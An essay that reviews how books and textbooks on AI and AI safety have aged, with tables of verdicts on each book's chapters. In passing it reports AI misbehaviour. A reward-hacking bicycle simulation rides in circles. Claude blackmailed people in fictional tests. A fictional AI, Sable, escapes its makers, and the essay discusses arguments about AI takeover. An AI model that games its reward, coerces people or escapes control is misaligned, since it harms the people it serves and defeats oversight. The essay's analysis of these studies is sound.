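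The chapters on reward have lasted well because they explain ideas through their history. One idea is temporal-difference learning, which lets a machine learn before it knows the final result. Suppose someone puts Friday's chance of rain at 80% on Monday, then lowers it to 60% on Tuesday. The drop suggests that Monday's estimate was too high, so a learner can correct it without waiting for Friday. The chapters also describe a simulated bicycle that was supposed to ride to a destination. The researchers rewarded it for getting closer, and it learned to ride in circles. Developers use different algorithms for language models, but they still have to watch for machines that collect the reward without doing the task.

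Christian's chapter on imitation describes ALVINN, a computer that steered a military vehicle between Pittsburgh and Lake Erie in the early 1990s after learning from a human driver. Systems that learn by imitation tend to recover poorly from mistakes. A good driver seldom leaves the lane, so the computer gets few examples of how to get back. After one small mistake it is in an unfamiliar position, where it is more likely to make another. One remedy is to let the computer drive while a person records what it should have done.

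This chapter proved more relevant to chatbots than readers in 2020 could easily have seen. A language model first learns to imitate text, and OpenAI then trained InstructGPT to imitate good answers written by people. When Claude 4 had to act on its own with software tools, its chat training did not fully prepare it, much as ALVINN's training examples did not prepare it for the edge of the road. Christian explained the weakness correctly but could not connect it to systems that did not yet exist.

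Two years before ChatGPT, he also described how people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip in about an hour by repeatedly choosing the better of two clips, which is the same idea as RLHF. In *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian* (Hamilton, 2024), he said that RLHF and Constitutional AI had been more successful than he would have imagined "even a couple years ago", and that nobody knew how well they would work on more capable models. He now hopes judges, doctors and policymakers will use the book to learn the basic concepts of machine learning. It is more useful for that than for learning how a current chatbot works.

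### AI Snake Oil

In their fourth chapter, Narayanan and Kapoor trace the development of generative AI from the simple neural networks of the 1950s to image generators and chatbots. That history is still accurate, but their explanation of why chatbots make things up so fluently has aged. They write that developers train chatbots to produce plausible text, with no regard for whether it is true.

That was a fair description of the models they knew. But OpenAI released its preview of o1 in the month the book went on sale, and reasoning models like it are also trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In mathematics and programming, this rewards the model for being right. The explanation was incomplete almost immediately, and the Riemann proof shows how much it leaves out. Every step of that proof passed a checker, whose results don't depend on how fluent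 the prose is. The warning still applies to questions with no such check, including many that people ask about their health, their work or the news.

In the next chapter, Narayanan and Kapoor consider whether advanced AI threatens humanity's existence. They describe a "ladder of generality", in which each new rung lets people use a computer for a wider range of tasks with less effort. Early machines could do only one job. Later ones ran any program, then learned from examples, and then followed instructions in ordinary language. Narayanan and Kapoor expected more rungs but did not claim to know what those would be, so the ladder has lasted, though a reader in 2026 would want it to include models that reason at length and act on their own.

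They also doubt the story in which a machine told to make paperclips turns the world into paperclips. They argue that a machine capable of taking over the world would have enough common sense not to take the instruction so literally. This resembles Davis's argument from a decade earlier, and the evidence since then is similarly mixed. Language models do usually grasp what people mean. But Claude was not misreading an instruction in the blackmail tests, so common sense alone does not guarantee good behaviour. The tests used fictional scenarios, and the model was nowhere near able to take over the world, so they don't settle whether the larger danger is real.

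Much of the chapter is about policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think people who misuse AI are a more pressing danger than AI acting on its own. They doubt that governments can keep powerful AI from everyone who might misuse it, and would rather strengthen likely targets, such as computer networks. Better models make those defences more urgent but also help attackers, so this argument is still open too.

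AI's mathematical results in 2026 are a weak reason to dismiss Narayanan and Kapoor's book. Its main target is predictive AI, such as software that claims to identify future criminals or good employees. Those predictions depend on chance events and on information nobody has collected. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is no evidence that a computer can predict whether a particular person will lose a job or commit a crime. For the same reason, the chapters on prediction are likely to age better than the one on chatbots.

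### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a machine far more capable than people, using anything like current methods, everyone will die. They reason roughly that developers train modern AI instead of designing its behaviour piece by piece, so the machine acquires drives that nobody chose and that may differ from what its makers wanted. In their view, a superhuman machine with such drives would have reasons to take resources that people need to live, and people would lose the resulting conflict.

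Nobody can judge the conclusion yet, because it is a forecast about a machine that does not exist, but we can check some of the premises. The first has held up, since Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer have a complete explanation of their models as their main research goal. The evidence on the second is mixed. Training Claude on examples of good behaviour, together with the reasons for it, cut its misbehaviour in tests to about 3%. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that 3% is far too much when one failure could be fatal, and that a cleverer machine might hide its intentions. Critics can argue that the figure fell a long way within a year or so, and that Yudkowsky and Soares assume this progress will stop before it is good enough.

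The words "anything like current methods" also make it hard to tell when the argument is out of date. If developers find a very different way to train AI, the warning may not apply to AI trained that way, even though nothing in the book will have become false. Anyone relying on the book in ten years would have to check how much training methods have changed.

The middle of Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes from the company that made it. Early in the story, the company sets Sable to work on famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Claude helped to prove the hypothesis fourteen months after the book appeared, so a detail that suggested the near future in 2025 is now out of date. Yudkowsky and Soares offered the story as one example of how things could go, so it is unfair to grade each event as a forecast. The proof shows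 that an AI can reach Sable's level in at least one field, but it has no bearing on whether such an AI would try to escape.

The printed figures include clearer mistakes. *Errata*, a page on the book's website, corrects three statements in the first printing, including two dates. The book said the social-media bot @truth_terminal appeared in 2023, but it appeared in 2024. The book also dated the paper that introduced the transformer to 2018, the year of the first GPT model, instead of 2017. Both correct dates were public long before the book went to press, so neither error came from the passage of time.

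The most important correction concerns how quickly the computing power needed for training falls. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in the book that nearly every year researchers find methods that can train a model as powerful as the previous year's best, "often" with only 10% or 1% of the computing power. They later changed "often" to "sometimes" and gave 33% as the usual figure in recent years. They explained that the larger reductions come from new methods that let AI do qualitatively new things, which are harder to measure and do not usually arrive every year.

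The difference grows quickly when the saving repeats. After three years, a model that originally needed 100 units of computing power would need:

| Computing power needed each year, compared with the year before | Units after three years |
|---|---|
| 33% | 3.6 |
| 10% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.0001 |

At the corrected rate, a tenfold saving takes about 25 months instead of one year. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to limit the number of advanced chips anyone can use for AI and to stop the publication of more efficient training methods. Without the second measure, a small collection of chips would eventually be enough to build a dangerous model. The correction gives governments roughly twice as long to act, which matters for judging urgency, but the reason for the second measure remains.

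### The verdicts

The times in the table run from each book's publication. "Open" means informed people still disagree about an argument, and "not due" means the event that would settle a forecast has not happened.

| Book and chapter or passage | Kind of statement | Verdict | Time until it aged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence*, chapter 1: Go programs might win in about a decade | Forecast | False as a date, because it was too slow | 1 year 8 months |
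| *Superintelligence*, chapter 1: human-level language nearly amounts to general intelligence | Conceptual argument | Open | – |
| *Superintelligence*, chapter 2: AI as a route | Current systems | Incomplete since the transformer | 2 years 11 months |
| *Superintelligence*, chapter 2: brain emulation and genetic enhancement | Forecast | Not due | – |
| *Superintelligence*, chapter 12: ways to give machines values | Named techniques | Incomplete since Constitutional AI | 8 years 5 months |
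| *Human Compatible*, chapter 3: language as a missing breakthrough | Current systems | Superseded by ChatGPT | 3 years 1 month |
| *Human Compatible*, later chapters: machines uncertain of human preferences | Named technique and conceptual argument | Technique incomplete since InstructGPT; argument open | 2 years 5 months for the technique |
| *The Alignment Problem*, chapter 1: word embeddings | Current systems | Superseded as an account of language models | Before delivery |
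| *The Alignment Problem*, chapter 2: fairness | History and conceptual argument | Still right | – |
| *The Alignment Problem*, chapter 3: transparency | Named techniques | Incomplete | About 3 years |
| *The Alignment Problem*, chapters 4 and 5: reward | History and conceptual argument | Still right | – |
| *The Alignment Problem*, chapter 7: imitation | Named techniques | Incomplete since InstructGPT | 1 year 5 months |
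| *AI Snake Oil*, chapter 4: chatbots learn to be plausible | Named techniques | Incomplete since o1 | Less than a month |
| *AI Snake Oil*, chapter 5: existential risk | Conceptual argument | Open | – |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: central argument | Conceptual argument and forecast | Argument open; forecast not due | – |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, page 213: yearly efficiency gains | Current systems | False when printed | Wrong from the start |
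| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, pages 137 and 213: two dates | History | False when printed | Wrong from the start |

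## Which parts of the textbooks aged fastest

In the two main textbooks, as in the popular books, descriptions of current AI systems and the companies that make them went out of date first. Mathematics and ideas from older disciplines have lasted much better. But a lecturer may teach from the same edition for ten years, so a topic missing from that edition can stay out of the course long after researchers have recognised its importance.

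### The editions of *A Modern Approach*

The four editions of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* came out in 1995, 2003, 2010 and 2020, at intervals of eight, seven and ten years. In late November 2026, six years and seven months after the fourth edition went on sale, the publisher, Pearson, was still selling it, and Norvig's personal website listed nothing newer. If the next interval is also seven to ten years, the fifth edition will come out between 2027 and 2030.

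Pearson's catalogue can make the fourth edition look newer than it is. It lists the original, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), with a publication date of 28 April 2020 and a copyright year of 2021, and the electronic version, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), with 21 December 2021 and 2022. Pearson's *Artificial Intelligence* page dates the Global Edition to 13 May 2021, but another entry, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dates it to 29 July 2024. The Global Edition has an extra chapter on using prior knowledge in learning, but the table of contents in Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* shows the same sections on language and safety as the American version.

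In the preface, Russell and Norvig estimate that about 25% of the fourth edition is new and that they largely rewrote the rest. Of its citations, 22% are to works published after 2010. The rest were to works at least nine years old, whereas the earlier alignment work that Ouyang and colleagues cite had a median age of three years. Old references are reasonable in an introduction to a field with seventy years of research, and they suggest that much of the book does not depend on recent findings.

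| Subject in the fourth edition | Chapters | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 3–5 | 117 |
| Probability | 12–15 | 143 |
| Language, mainly older methods | 23 | 33 |
| Deep learning for language | 24 | 25 |
| Philosophy, ethics and safety | 27 | 31 |

The material on natural language processing aged fastest, although chapter 24 was up to date for early 2020. Its contributing writers, Jacob Devlin and Ming-Wei Chang, had helped create BERT, a widely used Google language model from 2018. The chapter starts with word embeddings and goes on to the transformer, which it covers in about three pages. Christian's *The Alignment Problem* came out five months later but stopped at embeddings. The textbook was probably more current because specialists wrote the chapter.

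Devlin and Chang next cover pretraining and transfer learning, in which developers train a model on a large amount of text and then train it further, or fine-tune it, for a particular task. On 28 May 2020, a month after the fourth edition came out, Kaplan, Dhariwal and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, without fine-tuning. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest version of its predecessor, GPT-2, according to figures in a programming book from Packt.

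Kaplan and colleagues reported that GPT-3 was only sometimes competitive with the best fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning was not obsolete. But the chapter was now incomplete, because students also needed to know that a model could pick up a task from its input. By November 2022, ChatGPT had certainly made the chapter's closing section on the state of the art out of date.

The pages on search have barely aged. A search algorithm looks for a series of steps that leads to a goal, such as a route between two towns. The best-known one, A*, gives each partial route n a score:

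f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

A* scores each partial route as g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the distance covered so far and h(n) is an estimate of the distance left. It always extends the partial route with the lowest score. Suppose it has found a complete route of 10 km, and every other partial route scores 10 or more. If the estimates are never too high, none of those routes can turn out shorter than 10 km, so A* can stop. The algorithm dates from 1968, and later research could not have made this proof wrong.

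Probability is just as stable. The Foresight Institute's summary of a talk by Norvig describes uncertainty as the main enemy in AI, and reasoning about it as a key point of the original textbook. Suppose that 1% of the requests a chatbot receives are harmful, and that a monitor flags 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged request is harmful:

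(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

Someone who had learned the rule in 1995 could have done this calculation, even though there were no such chatbots to monitor then. But search still gets more than four times as many pages as deep learning for language. Russell and Norvig would probably divide the pages differently in 2026, even if they had few sentences on search to correct.

The fourth edition also changed the book's definition of AI. Earlier editions assumed that designers give a machine a fixed objective. In the fourth, the machine may be "uncertain about the true objectives of the humans" it works for, as Russell also proposes in *Human Compatible*. Chapter 16 has four pages on unknown preferences, and chapter 22 has three on inverse reinforcement learning and a related method.

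The new definition fits later practice only partly. In RLHF, the reward model learns its objective from people, but nothing in the method keeps the language model uncertain about what they want. Whether it should be uncertain is an open question. The coverage of techniques has been incomplete since March 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT. A student cannot learn from a 2020 book how developers turn a language model into an assistant.

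### Hendrycks on current AI

Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, was online by May 2024 and came out in hardback on 31 December, but some of the text is older. In the printed book, the reading list for the chapter on cooperation dates the last visit to several web pages to 14 October 2023. Hendrycks revised that chapter later, since he mentions the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

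The copyright page includes a library classification dated 28 September 2024, so the publisher, CRC Press, finished that page no earlier than about three months before publication. The chapters may have been final well before then. Hendrycks supplied print-ready pages, and the governance chapter still contains two typesetting codes, "chap:CAP" and "sec:ai-race", where cross-references should be.

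In the first chapter, Hendrycks divides catastrophic risks into malicious use, an AI race, accidents within organisations, and AIs that people cannot control. These categories are still useful, but some of the examples are dated. In 2023 someone instructed ChaosGPT, a program built on GPT-4, to "destroy humanity". Hendrycks writes that it "lacked the ability to successfully formulate long-term plans" or hack computers. This is true of ChaosGPT but a poor guide to later AI agents, systems that act on their own to reach a goal. By mid-2025 Claude 4 was using software tools independently. Hendrycks also writes that it is "unclear" whether AI will help cyberattackers or defenders more, and people still disagree about this.

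The second chapter explains how AI works and includes scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as developers use more computing power, data and parameters. In a simple version, the error falls with computing power C like this:

error = a × C^(−b)

The constants a and b come from experiments. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power would cut the remaining error by about 11%. OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, showed that a model could also do better by spending more computing power on reasoning before it answers. The preview came out four months after the textbook was online and more than three months before the hardback, so an explanation of scaling that covers only training was correct but incomplete when the hardback went on sale.

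The third chapter covers the safety of single systems, including ways to understand what happens inside a model. The sample answers to the book's online review questions, on the page *Monitoring*, distinguish mechanistic interpretability from representation engineering. In representation engineering, researchers start with a concept, find how the model represents it, and use that to analyse or control the model.

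The textbook definitions of mechanistic interpretability and representation engineering are still right. But a student now also needs to know why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped aiming to explain models fully, a change it announced in December 2025. Steering vectors, which are still widely used, are closer to representation engineering than to mechanistic interpretability.

The third chapter is 61 pages long, but only about two of those pages come under the heading "Techniques to Control AI Systems". Most of the chapter is about problems, such as deception and machines that exploit a flawed measure of success. This helps keep the chapter current, because the problems have changed more slowly than the methods. But a student who wants to know how companies train their models to behave well has to look elsewhere.

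The governance chapter aged fastest where Hendrycks describes particular companies. He writes that OpenAI is a limited partnership owned by a non-profit and that it caps its investors' returns. In October 2025, ten months after the hardback came out, OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation and dropped the cap. Hendrycks had recommended that AI companies consider new arrangements, including the "capped-profit structure". A lecturer teaching that recommendation would now have to explain why the structure's best-known user gave it up.

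His description of safety disclosure is also now incomplete. He writes that some organisations "disclose parts of their safety strategy", which sounds voluntary, but since January 2026 a California law has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. His date of 2016 for Google's purchase of DeepMind was wrong from the start, since the purchase took place in 2014.

The same chapter's discussion of economic growth has lasted better. Hendrycks argues that tasks machines cannot do may hold back the whole economy, and gives slow progress in robotics as a possible cause. If 10% of the time needed to make a product goes on work that nobody can speed up, then production can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly:

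1 / 0.1 = 10

The calculation holds no matter how good robots become, although better robots would reduce the 10%. Hendrycks allowed for this by noting early signs that progress in robotics might speed up.

### Ideas from older disciplines

Hendrycks chose what the Center for AI Safety calls "time-tested" frameworks. Chapters 4 to 7 borrow from engineering, the study of complex systems, philosophy, economics, game theory and biology. *Safety Engineering* (Hendrycks, 2024), the online version of chapter 4, recommends five works with a median date of 2011. Four are books on accidents, risk and rare events, published between 1999 and 2012. The fifth is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which the company can rewrite at any time.

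The engineering chapter introduces "nines of reliability". A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. The difference matters for an AI agent that has to take many steps. If an agent takes 100 steps and each must succeed independently, its chance of finishing without a mistake is:

two nines: 0.99^100 ≈ 37%
three nines: 0.999^100 ≈ 90%

Engineers used this kind of calculation long before language models, and it became more relevant to AI once models could carry out long tasks. The chapter's principle of least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the permissions needed for the job, has also lasted. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) puts it first among ten principles for managing AI agents, which also include auditability and human oversight. The idea comes from computer security in the 1970s, so the fact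 that both works include it does not show that one influenced the other.

Researchers still use other parts of the same literature. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites a 1997 article by the safety scientist Jens Rasmussen on managing risk in a changing society. The forum post *Engineering a Safer World* takes its title and method from Nancy Leveson's 2011 book, which is on Hendrycks's reading list. The post presents loss of control over AI as a process that unfolds through weaknesses in several connected systems, rather than the single decisive moment many people would imagine.

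The chapter on cooperation includes a result about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. For example, each player might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

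Cooperation can last if there is always a chance, w, of another round. Suppose each player will cooperate until the other betrays, and then betray for ever. Cooperating is at least as good as betraying when:

3 / (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w / (1 − w)

This is true when w is at least one half. New AI models cannot change this result, though they could change how well the game describes competition between AI companies.

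Hendrycks also applies evolution to AI, arguing that natural selection will tend to favour selfish AIs. The argument depends on how far competition, rather than deliberate choice by developers, decides which AIs people copy and improve, which biology does not settle. Hendrycks accepts that people could select for AIs that faithfully help them, so the conclusion is still open.

The chapters on complex systems and ethics divide in a similar way. Definitions of feedback, fairness and moral uncertainty are still usable, as are the standard objections to theories of wellbeing. Nobody has settled which theory an AI should follow. Anthropic's long constitution of January 2026 would now be an obvious example for the ethics chapter, but its absence does not make any of the theories wrong.

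The borrowed material has lasted better than the accounts of current models, safety techniques and companies. The comparison is not quite fair, because Hendrycks picked ideas that had already survived for decades, and many of them aren't about AI until someone applies them to it. A lecturer checking whether one of these chapters is current can start with the applications.

### How courses keep old editions in use

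In 2013 MIRI said that 1,200 universities used *A Modern Approach*. The preface to the fourth edition gives a figure of over 1,400 schools, and Pearson now says more than 1,500 universities. These figures may overstate present use, because the preface's figure comes from a list of schools that "have used the book", which would still include schools that have stopped. But Five Books calls the book one of the top-ranked AI textbooks, citing the Open Syllabus Project, which collects course reading lists.

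A lecturer who replaces a textbook edition has to rewrite lectures, assignments and exams. Russell and Norvig expect each of their 28 chapters to fill about a week of lectures, and they provide exercises and code for the algorithms in several programming languages. Students also need shared definitions, and most of the old ones still work. These are good reasons to keep a textbook for several years, but they apply much less to a popular book, which most people read once.

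Deep learning began to work well in 2012, two years after the third edition's date, but it did not get its own chapter until 2020. A 2019 course that followed the third edition closely could have taught nothing false and still left out most of what researchers were then excited about.

Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, is in a similar position on a shorter timescale. The Center for AI Safety first ran its course on the book from July to October 2024, and the book's website was still inviting people to join in mid-2026. A student could get full marks for the model answer on interpretability without hearing that Google DeepMind had changed its aims.

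For students, a missing topic is usually worse than a false sentence. A lecturer can correct the date of the DeepMind purchase in a few seconds, but has to find readings, write exercises and drop something else to add RLHF to a course based on *A Modern Approach*. Students new to a subject also tend to take a textbook's contents as a guide to what matters, and cannot easily notice what is missing.

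For graduate courses, Russell and Norvig suggest adding some of the primary sources listed in the book's notes, but these are no newer than the book. A good lecturer reduces this problem by also assigning recent papers. Someone who studies alone gets less help, so an edition that is adequate in a classroom can be badly out of date for them.

No alignment textbook seems to have first appeared in print in 2025 or 2026. The nearest is Watson and Hessami's *Safer Agentic AI* (Kogan Page), a recent guide that covers goal and value alignment, transparency, governance and human control of autonomous systems, but it is not a course textbook. *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, a chapter of an online textbook, warns that "new insights could challenge" many of that textbook's broader judgements.

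### The verdicts on the textbooks

The times start on 28 April 2020 for *A Modern Approach* and on 31 December 2024, the hardback's publication date, for Hendrycks. As before, "open" means that informed people still disagree.

| Book and chapter or passage | Kind of statement | Verdict | Time until it aged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Modern Approach*, chapters 3–5: search | Named techniques | Still right | – |
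| *A Modern Approach*, chapters 12–15: probability | Named techniques | Still right | – |
| *A Modern Approach*, chapter 24: pretraining and fine-tuning | Named techniques | Incomplete since GPT-3 | 1 month |
| *A Modern Approach*, chapter 24: state of the art | Current systems | Superseded by ChatGPT at the latest | 2 years 7 months or less |
| *A Modern Approach*, definition of AI: machines uncertain of human objectives | Conceptual argument | Open | – |
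| *A Modern Approach*, chapters 16, 22 and 27: safety techniques | Named techniques | Incomplete since InstructGPT | 1 year 10 months |
| Hendrycks, chapter 1: ChaosGPT's limits | History | Still right about ChaosGPT; incomplete as a guide to AI agents | About half a year |
| Hendrycks, chapter 1: whether AI favours cyberattack or defence | Forecast | Open | – |
| Hendrycks, chapter 2: scaling laws | Current systems | Incomplete since o1 | Before the hardback |
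| Hendrycks, chapter 3: transparency | Named techniques | Incomplete since Google DeepMind changed direction | 11 months |
| Hendrycks, chapter 4: safety engineering | Named techniques | Still right | – |
| Hendrycks, chapter 5: complex systems | Conceptual argument | Definitions still right; application to AI open | – |
| Hendrycks, chapter 6: ethics | Conceptual argument | Definitions still right; choice of theory open | – |
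| Hendrycks, chapter 7: cooperation and evolution | Conceptual argument | Game theory still right; selfish AIs open | – |
| Hendrycks, chapter 8: OpenAI's capped profits | Laws and organisations | Superseded by OpenAI's reorganisation | 10 months |
| Hendrycks, chapter 8: companies' safety disclosures | Laws and organisations | Incomplete since California's law | 1 year |
| Hendrycks, chapter 8: date of the DeepMind purchase | History | False when printed | Wrong from the start |

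## How authors write for a longer life

Authors can do little to shorten the months a publisher needs, but they decide what goes into the text until it is final. They can leave out material that will date quickly or word it so that it stays true, though either choice leaves the reader with less information.

### The five-year test

In *FAQ about the book and our writing process*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they knew publishing moves more slowly than AI, so they asked of every chapter and paragraph of *AI Snake Oil*, "will this be relevant in five years?" They kept commentary on the news for their newsletter, which overlaps very little with the book.

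The half-life formula shows how severe such a test is. With the same illustrative half-lives as before, 12 months for statements about current systems and 120 months for conceptual arguments, the shares still current after five years are:

2^(−60/12) ≈ 3%
2^(−60/120) ≈ 71%

An author who applied the test strictly would cut nearly every sentence about current models and keep most of the arguments.

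Narayanan and Kapoor also based their main claim, about predictive AI, on the limits that sociologists see to predicting human behaviour, which change more slowly than software. Their explanation of why chatbots make things up had no similarly stable basis. The topic presumably passed the five-year test, since people will still want to know in 2029 why chatbots make mistakes, but the explanation was incomplete within a month of publication.

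People who buy the book but never see the newsletter lose the most. They learn how to tell real advances from hype, but have to apply those lessons themselves to a product released last month. The introduction is probably the most current part of the book, because Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it last. They knew far more people would read it than the rest, and wanted to be sure of each chapter's message first.

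### Writing that fits any technology

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote mostly about what a very capable machine might do and much less about how it would work. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) explains two of the book's main ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine as clever as Einstein could want only to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. Neither idea depends on how programs worked in 2014, so the transformer did not make either out of date.

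Bostrom treated the speed of progress in the same general way:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of progress is the first divided by the second, so if the effort doubles and the difficulty halves, progress becomes four times as fast. The formula applies equally to neural networks, brain emulation and embryo selection, but nobody can use it to make forecasts until they have measured both quantities. Measuring them may be hard. Brundage reports that the researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between spending on a technology and its later rate of progress.

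Bostrom also covered several routes to superintelligence. He told Fitch, in an interview in *Letter from Utopia*, that he gave brain emulation a chapter because he assigned it some probability, though he thought other kinds of AI were more likely to come first. This protected the book in case AI research stalled, but some of its pages matter less now.

The book's general approach left some readers unsure how to use it. Brundage called the analysis in its last chapters "lucid, but fairly abstract". Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, for example, but gives little help in deciding which to slow or how. A January 2025 post on the blog Reading in the Lair criticized his "tech-agnostic" treatment as too coarse-grained because he does not look closely at teaching a machine values through language. Eden, reviewing the book in 2026, asked where the built-in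 safety functions it discusses were now, and could think of little beyond chatbots' refusal to share details of weapons of mass destruction. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had been training models on written rules and principles for years, but the book came out in 2014, too early to cover that work.

These are only a few readers' reactions, and Bostrom had a different aim. He told Fitch that he wanted to develop the concepts people needed to break a big problem into smaller ones, and that he wrote for an earlier version of himself. A researcher looking for a project could use an abstract idea that would leave a general reader stuck.

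Bostrom also writes in the preface to *Superintelligence* that "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong". The blog post *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016) includes the passage. He says he placed every "might" and "probably" deliberately, but thought these words insufficient without a general admission that he could be wrong. He adds that he considers the alternative views substantially worse.

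A general warning like this never goes out of date, but readers cannot tell from it which claims to distrust. A condition attached to a single claim, like the one in Bostrom's forecast about Go, is more useful because it shows readers what to check.

### Outcomes without dates

In their introduction, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "easy calls" from "hard calls". They consider it hard to predict when a technology will arrive, and say they do not know what the headlines about AI will be in two or ten years, or even whether we have ten years left. But they think it can be an easy call to predict what happens to everyone if someone builds superintelligence anytime soon. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes two of their comparisons. If you play the lottery, you will almost certainly lose, though nobody knows which numbers you will pick or which will come up. An ice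 cube in a glass of hot water will melt, even though nobody can follow every molecule.

Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares therefore leave open in the book: when superintelligence will come, whether it will grow out of language models, and what steps it will take to defeat people. A new model or a year of slow progress cannot refute them on these points, but the book also does not help readers decide how soon to act.

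A sum over the possible routes shows what an easy call requires:

P(outcome) = P(route 1) × P(outcome | route 1) + P(route 2) × P(outcome | route 2) + …

Here P(outcome | route 1) is the probability of the outcome if the first route happens. Suppose there are three routes, with chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. If each leads to disaster 95% of the time, the total chance of disaster is 95%, no matter how likely each route is. But if the first route leads to disaster only half the time, the total falls to about 73%. A forecaster can therefore ignore the route only if every likely route leads to the same outcome.

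Yudkowsky and Soares treat their story about Sable, the fictional AI, as one such route. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they write that it "isn't a prediction", and that a story becomes very unlikely after only a few choices, even if each is plausible. If a story makes ten independent choices, each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 11% (0.8^10). Another page on the site, *Why did you pick this setup?*, lists other ways the story could start, including one where progress stalls for years and one where there is never a sudden breakthrough.

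They also say there that their case rests on the arguments in Part I, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis could date a detail of the story without affecting those arguments. They set the story in the near future because that was easier to write, but this also made it likely to date quickly.

Quirk still thinks the story may do harm, because readers who dispute a detail might believe they have answered the whole book. Quirk also finds that the comparison with melting ice suggests more certainty than most readers will accept. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that easy calls can fail, and give the example of Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her.

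### History and dates

Christian explained much of *The Alignment Problem* through people and their experiments. His account of ALVINN's drives in the early 1990s cannot go out of date, and it still illustrates the weakness of learning by imitation. But such stories take up space, and the newest research often has no story yet. An author also has to guess which episodes will matter, and Christian chose word embeddings over transformers.

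Putting a date in the sentence gives some of the same protection in a few words. Bostrom's description of Go programs begins "As of 2012", so nobody can mistake it for a description of today's. But in another passage he calls China's Tianhe-2 "currently the world's most powerful supercomputer", and a faster machine overtook it in 2016. He gives its speed as 3.39 × 10^16 operations per second, and compares this with the 10^31 to 10^44 that he thinks it would take to simulate the evolution of intelligence within a year. By his estimate, ordinary computers had been getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that rate, closing the gap would take:

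low estimate: (31 − 16.5) × 6.7 ≈ 97 years
high estimate: (44 − 16.5) × 6.7 ≈ 184 years

Bostrom concluded that a century would not be enough, which is true except at the very bottom of the range. Starting with a computer a hundred times as fast would shorten both periods by only about 13 years. The word "currently" was out of date within two years of publication, but a reader can substitute a newer computer and see that most of the argument still holds.

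### Rewriting a sentence about o1

Yudkowsky and Soares had to describe current AI, and they write that OpenAI's o1 knows more than any single person but is still "in some important sense 'shallow'" compared with a twelve-year-old. They name the model, present the judgement as their own impression, and add that it will not stay true forever. A less careful author might have written the first of the three invented sentences in this table.

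| Sentence | What could make it false later | What the reader does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| "Today's best AI is shallower than a twelve-year-old." | A single new model | Which model the author had in mind |
| "In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 seemed to us shallower than a twelve-year-old." | Nothing | Whether newer models are shallow too |
| "An AI can know more than any person and still think less deeply than a child." | Nothing, if one such AI has existed | Which AI, when, and how good AI had become |

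The second sentence stays true because it now describes the past. But OpenAI released GPT-5 a month before the book went on sale, so even the first buyers needed to know how o1 compared with GPT-5. The third sentence is even less likely to become false, but a reader who wants to know whether a chatbot can do their job would learn almost nothing from it.

An author can keep more of the information by combining the last two: "An AI can know more than any person and still think less deeply than a child, as OpenAI's o1, then one of the most capable models, seemed to us to do in early 2025." That takes 34 words instead of eight, and no wording can include how the best AI compares with a child on the day someone reads it. But the author could describe a task that o1 failed, so that the reader could try it on a newer model.

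### When no result could count against an argument

An argument can last because it is right or because no new result could count against it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of writing a book whose argument is of the second kind. They have a stake in the dispute, as the essay appears on the website of their company, Mechanize, and opens by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world. In the book's chapter on why training produces the wrong motives, Barnett and his colleagues count about 800 words of dialogue between fictional aliens and more than 1,400 about an imaginary AI company, but effectively no empirical research. They object that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable", though they don't demand a real superintelligence as evidence.

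Yudkowsky set a similar standard in *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, where he tells readers to ask what a belief rules out. His forecast meets that standard, because it would be false if someone built superintelligence with current methods and people survived. But if the forecast is true, nobody will be left to benefit from the test, so the useful question is what we can learn from today's models.

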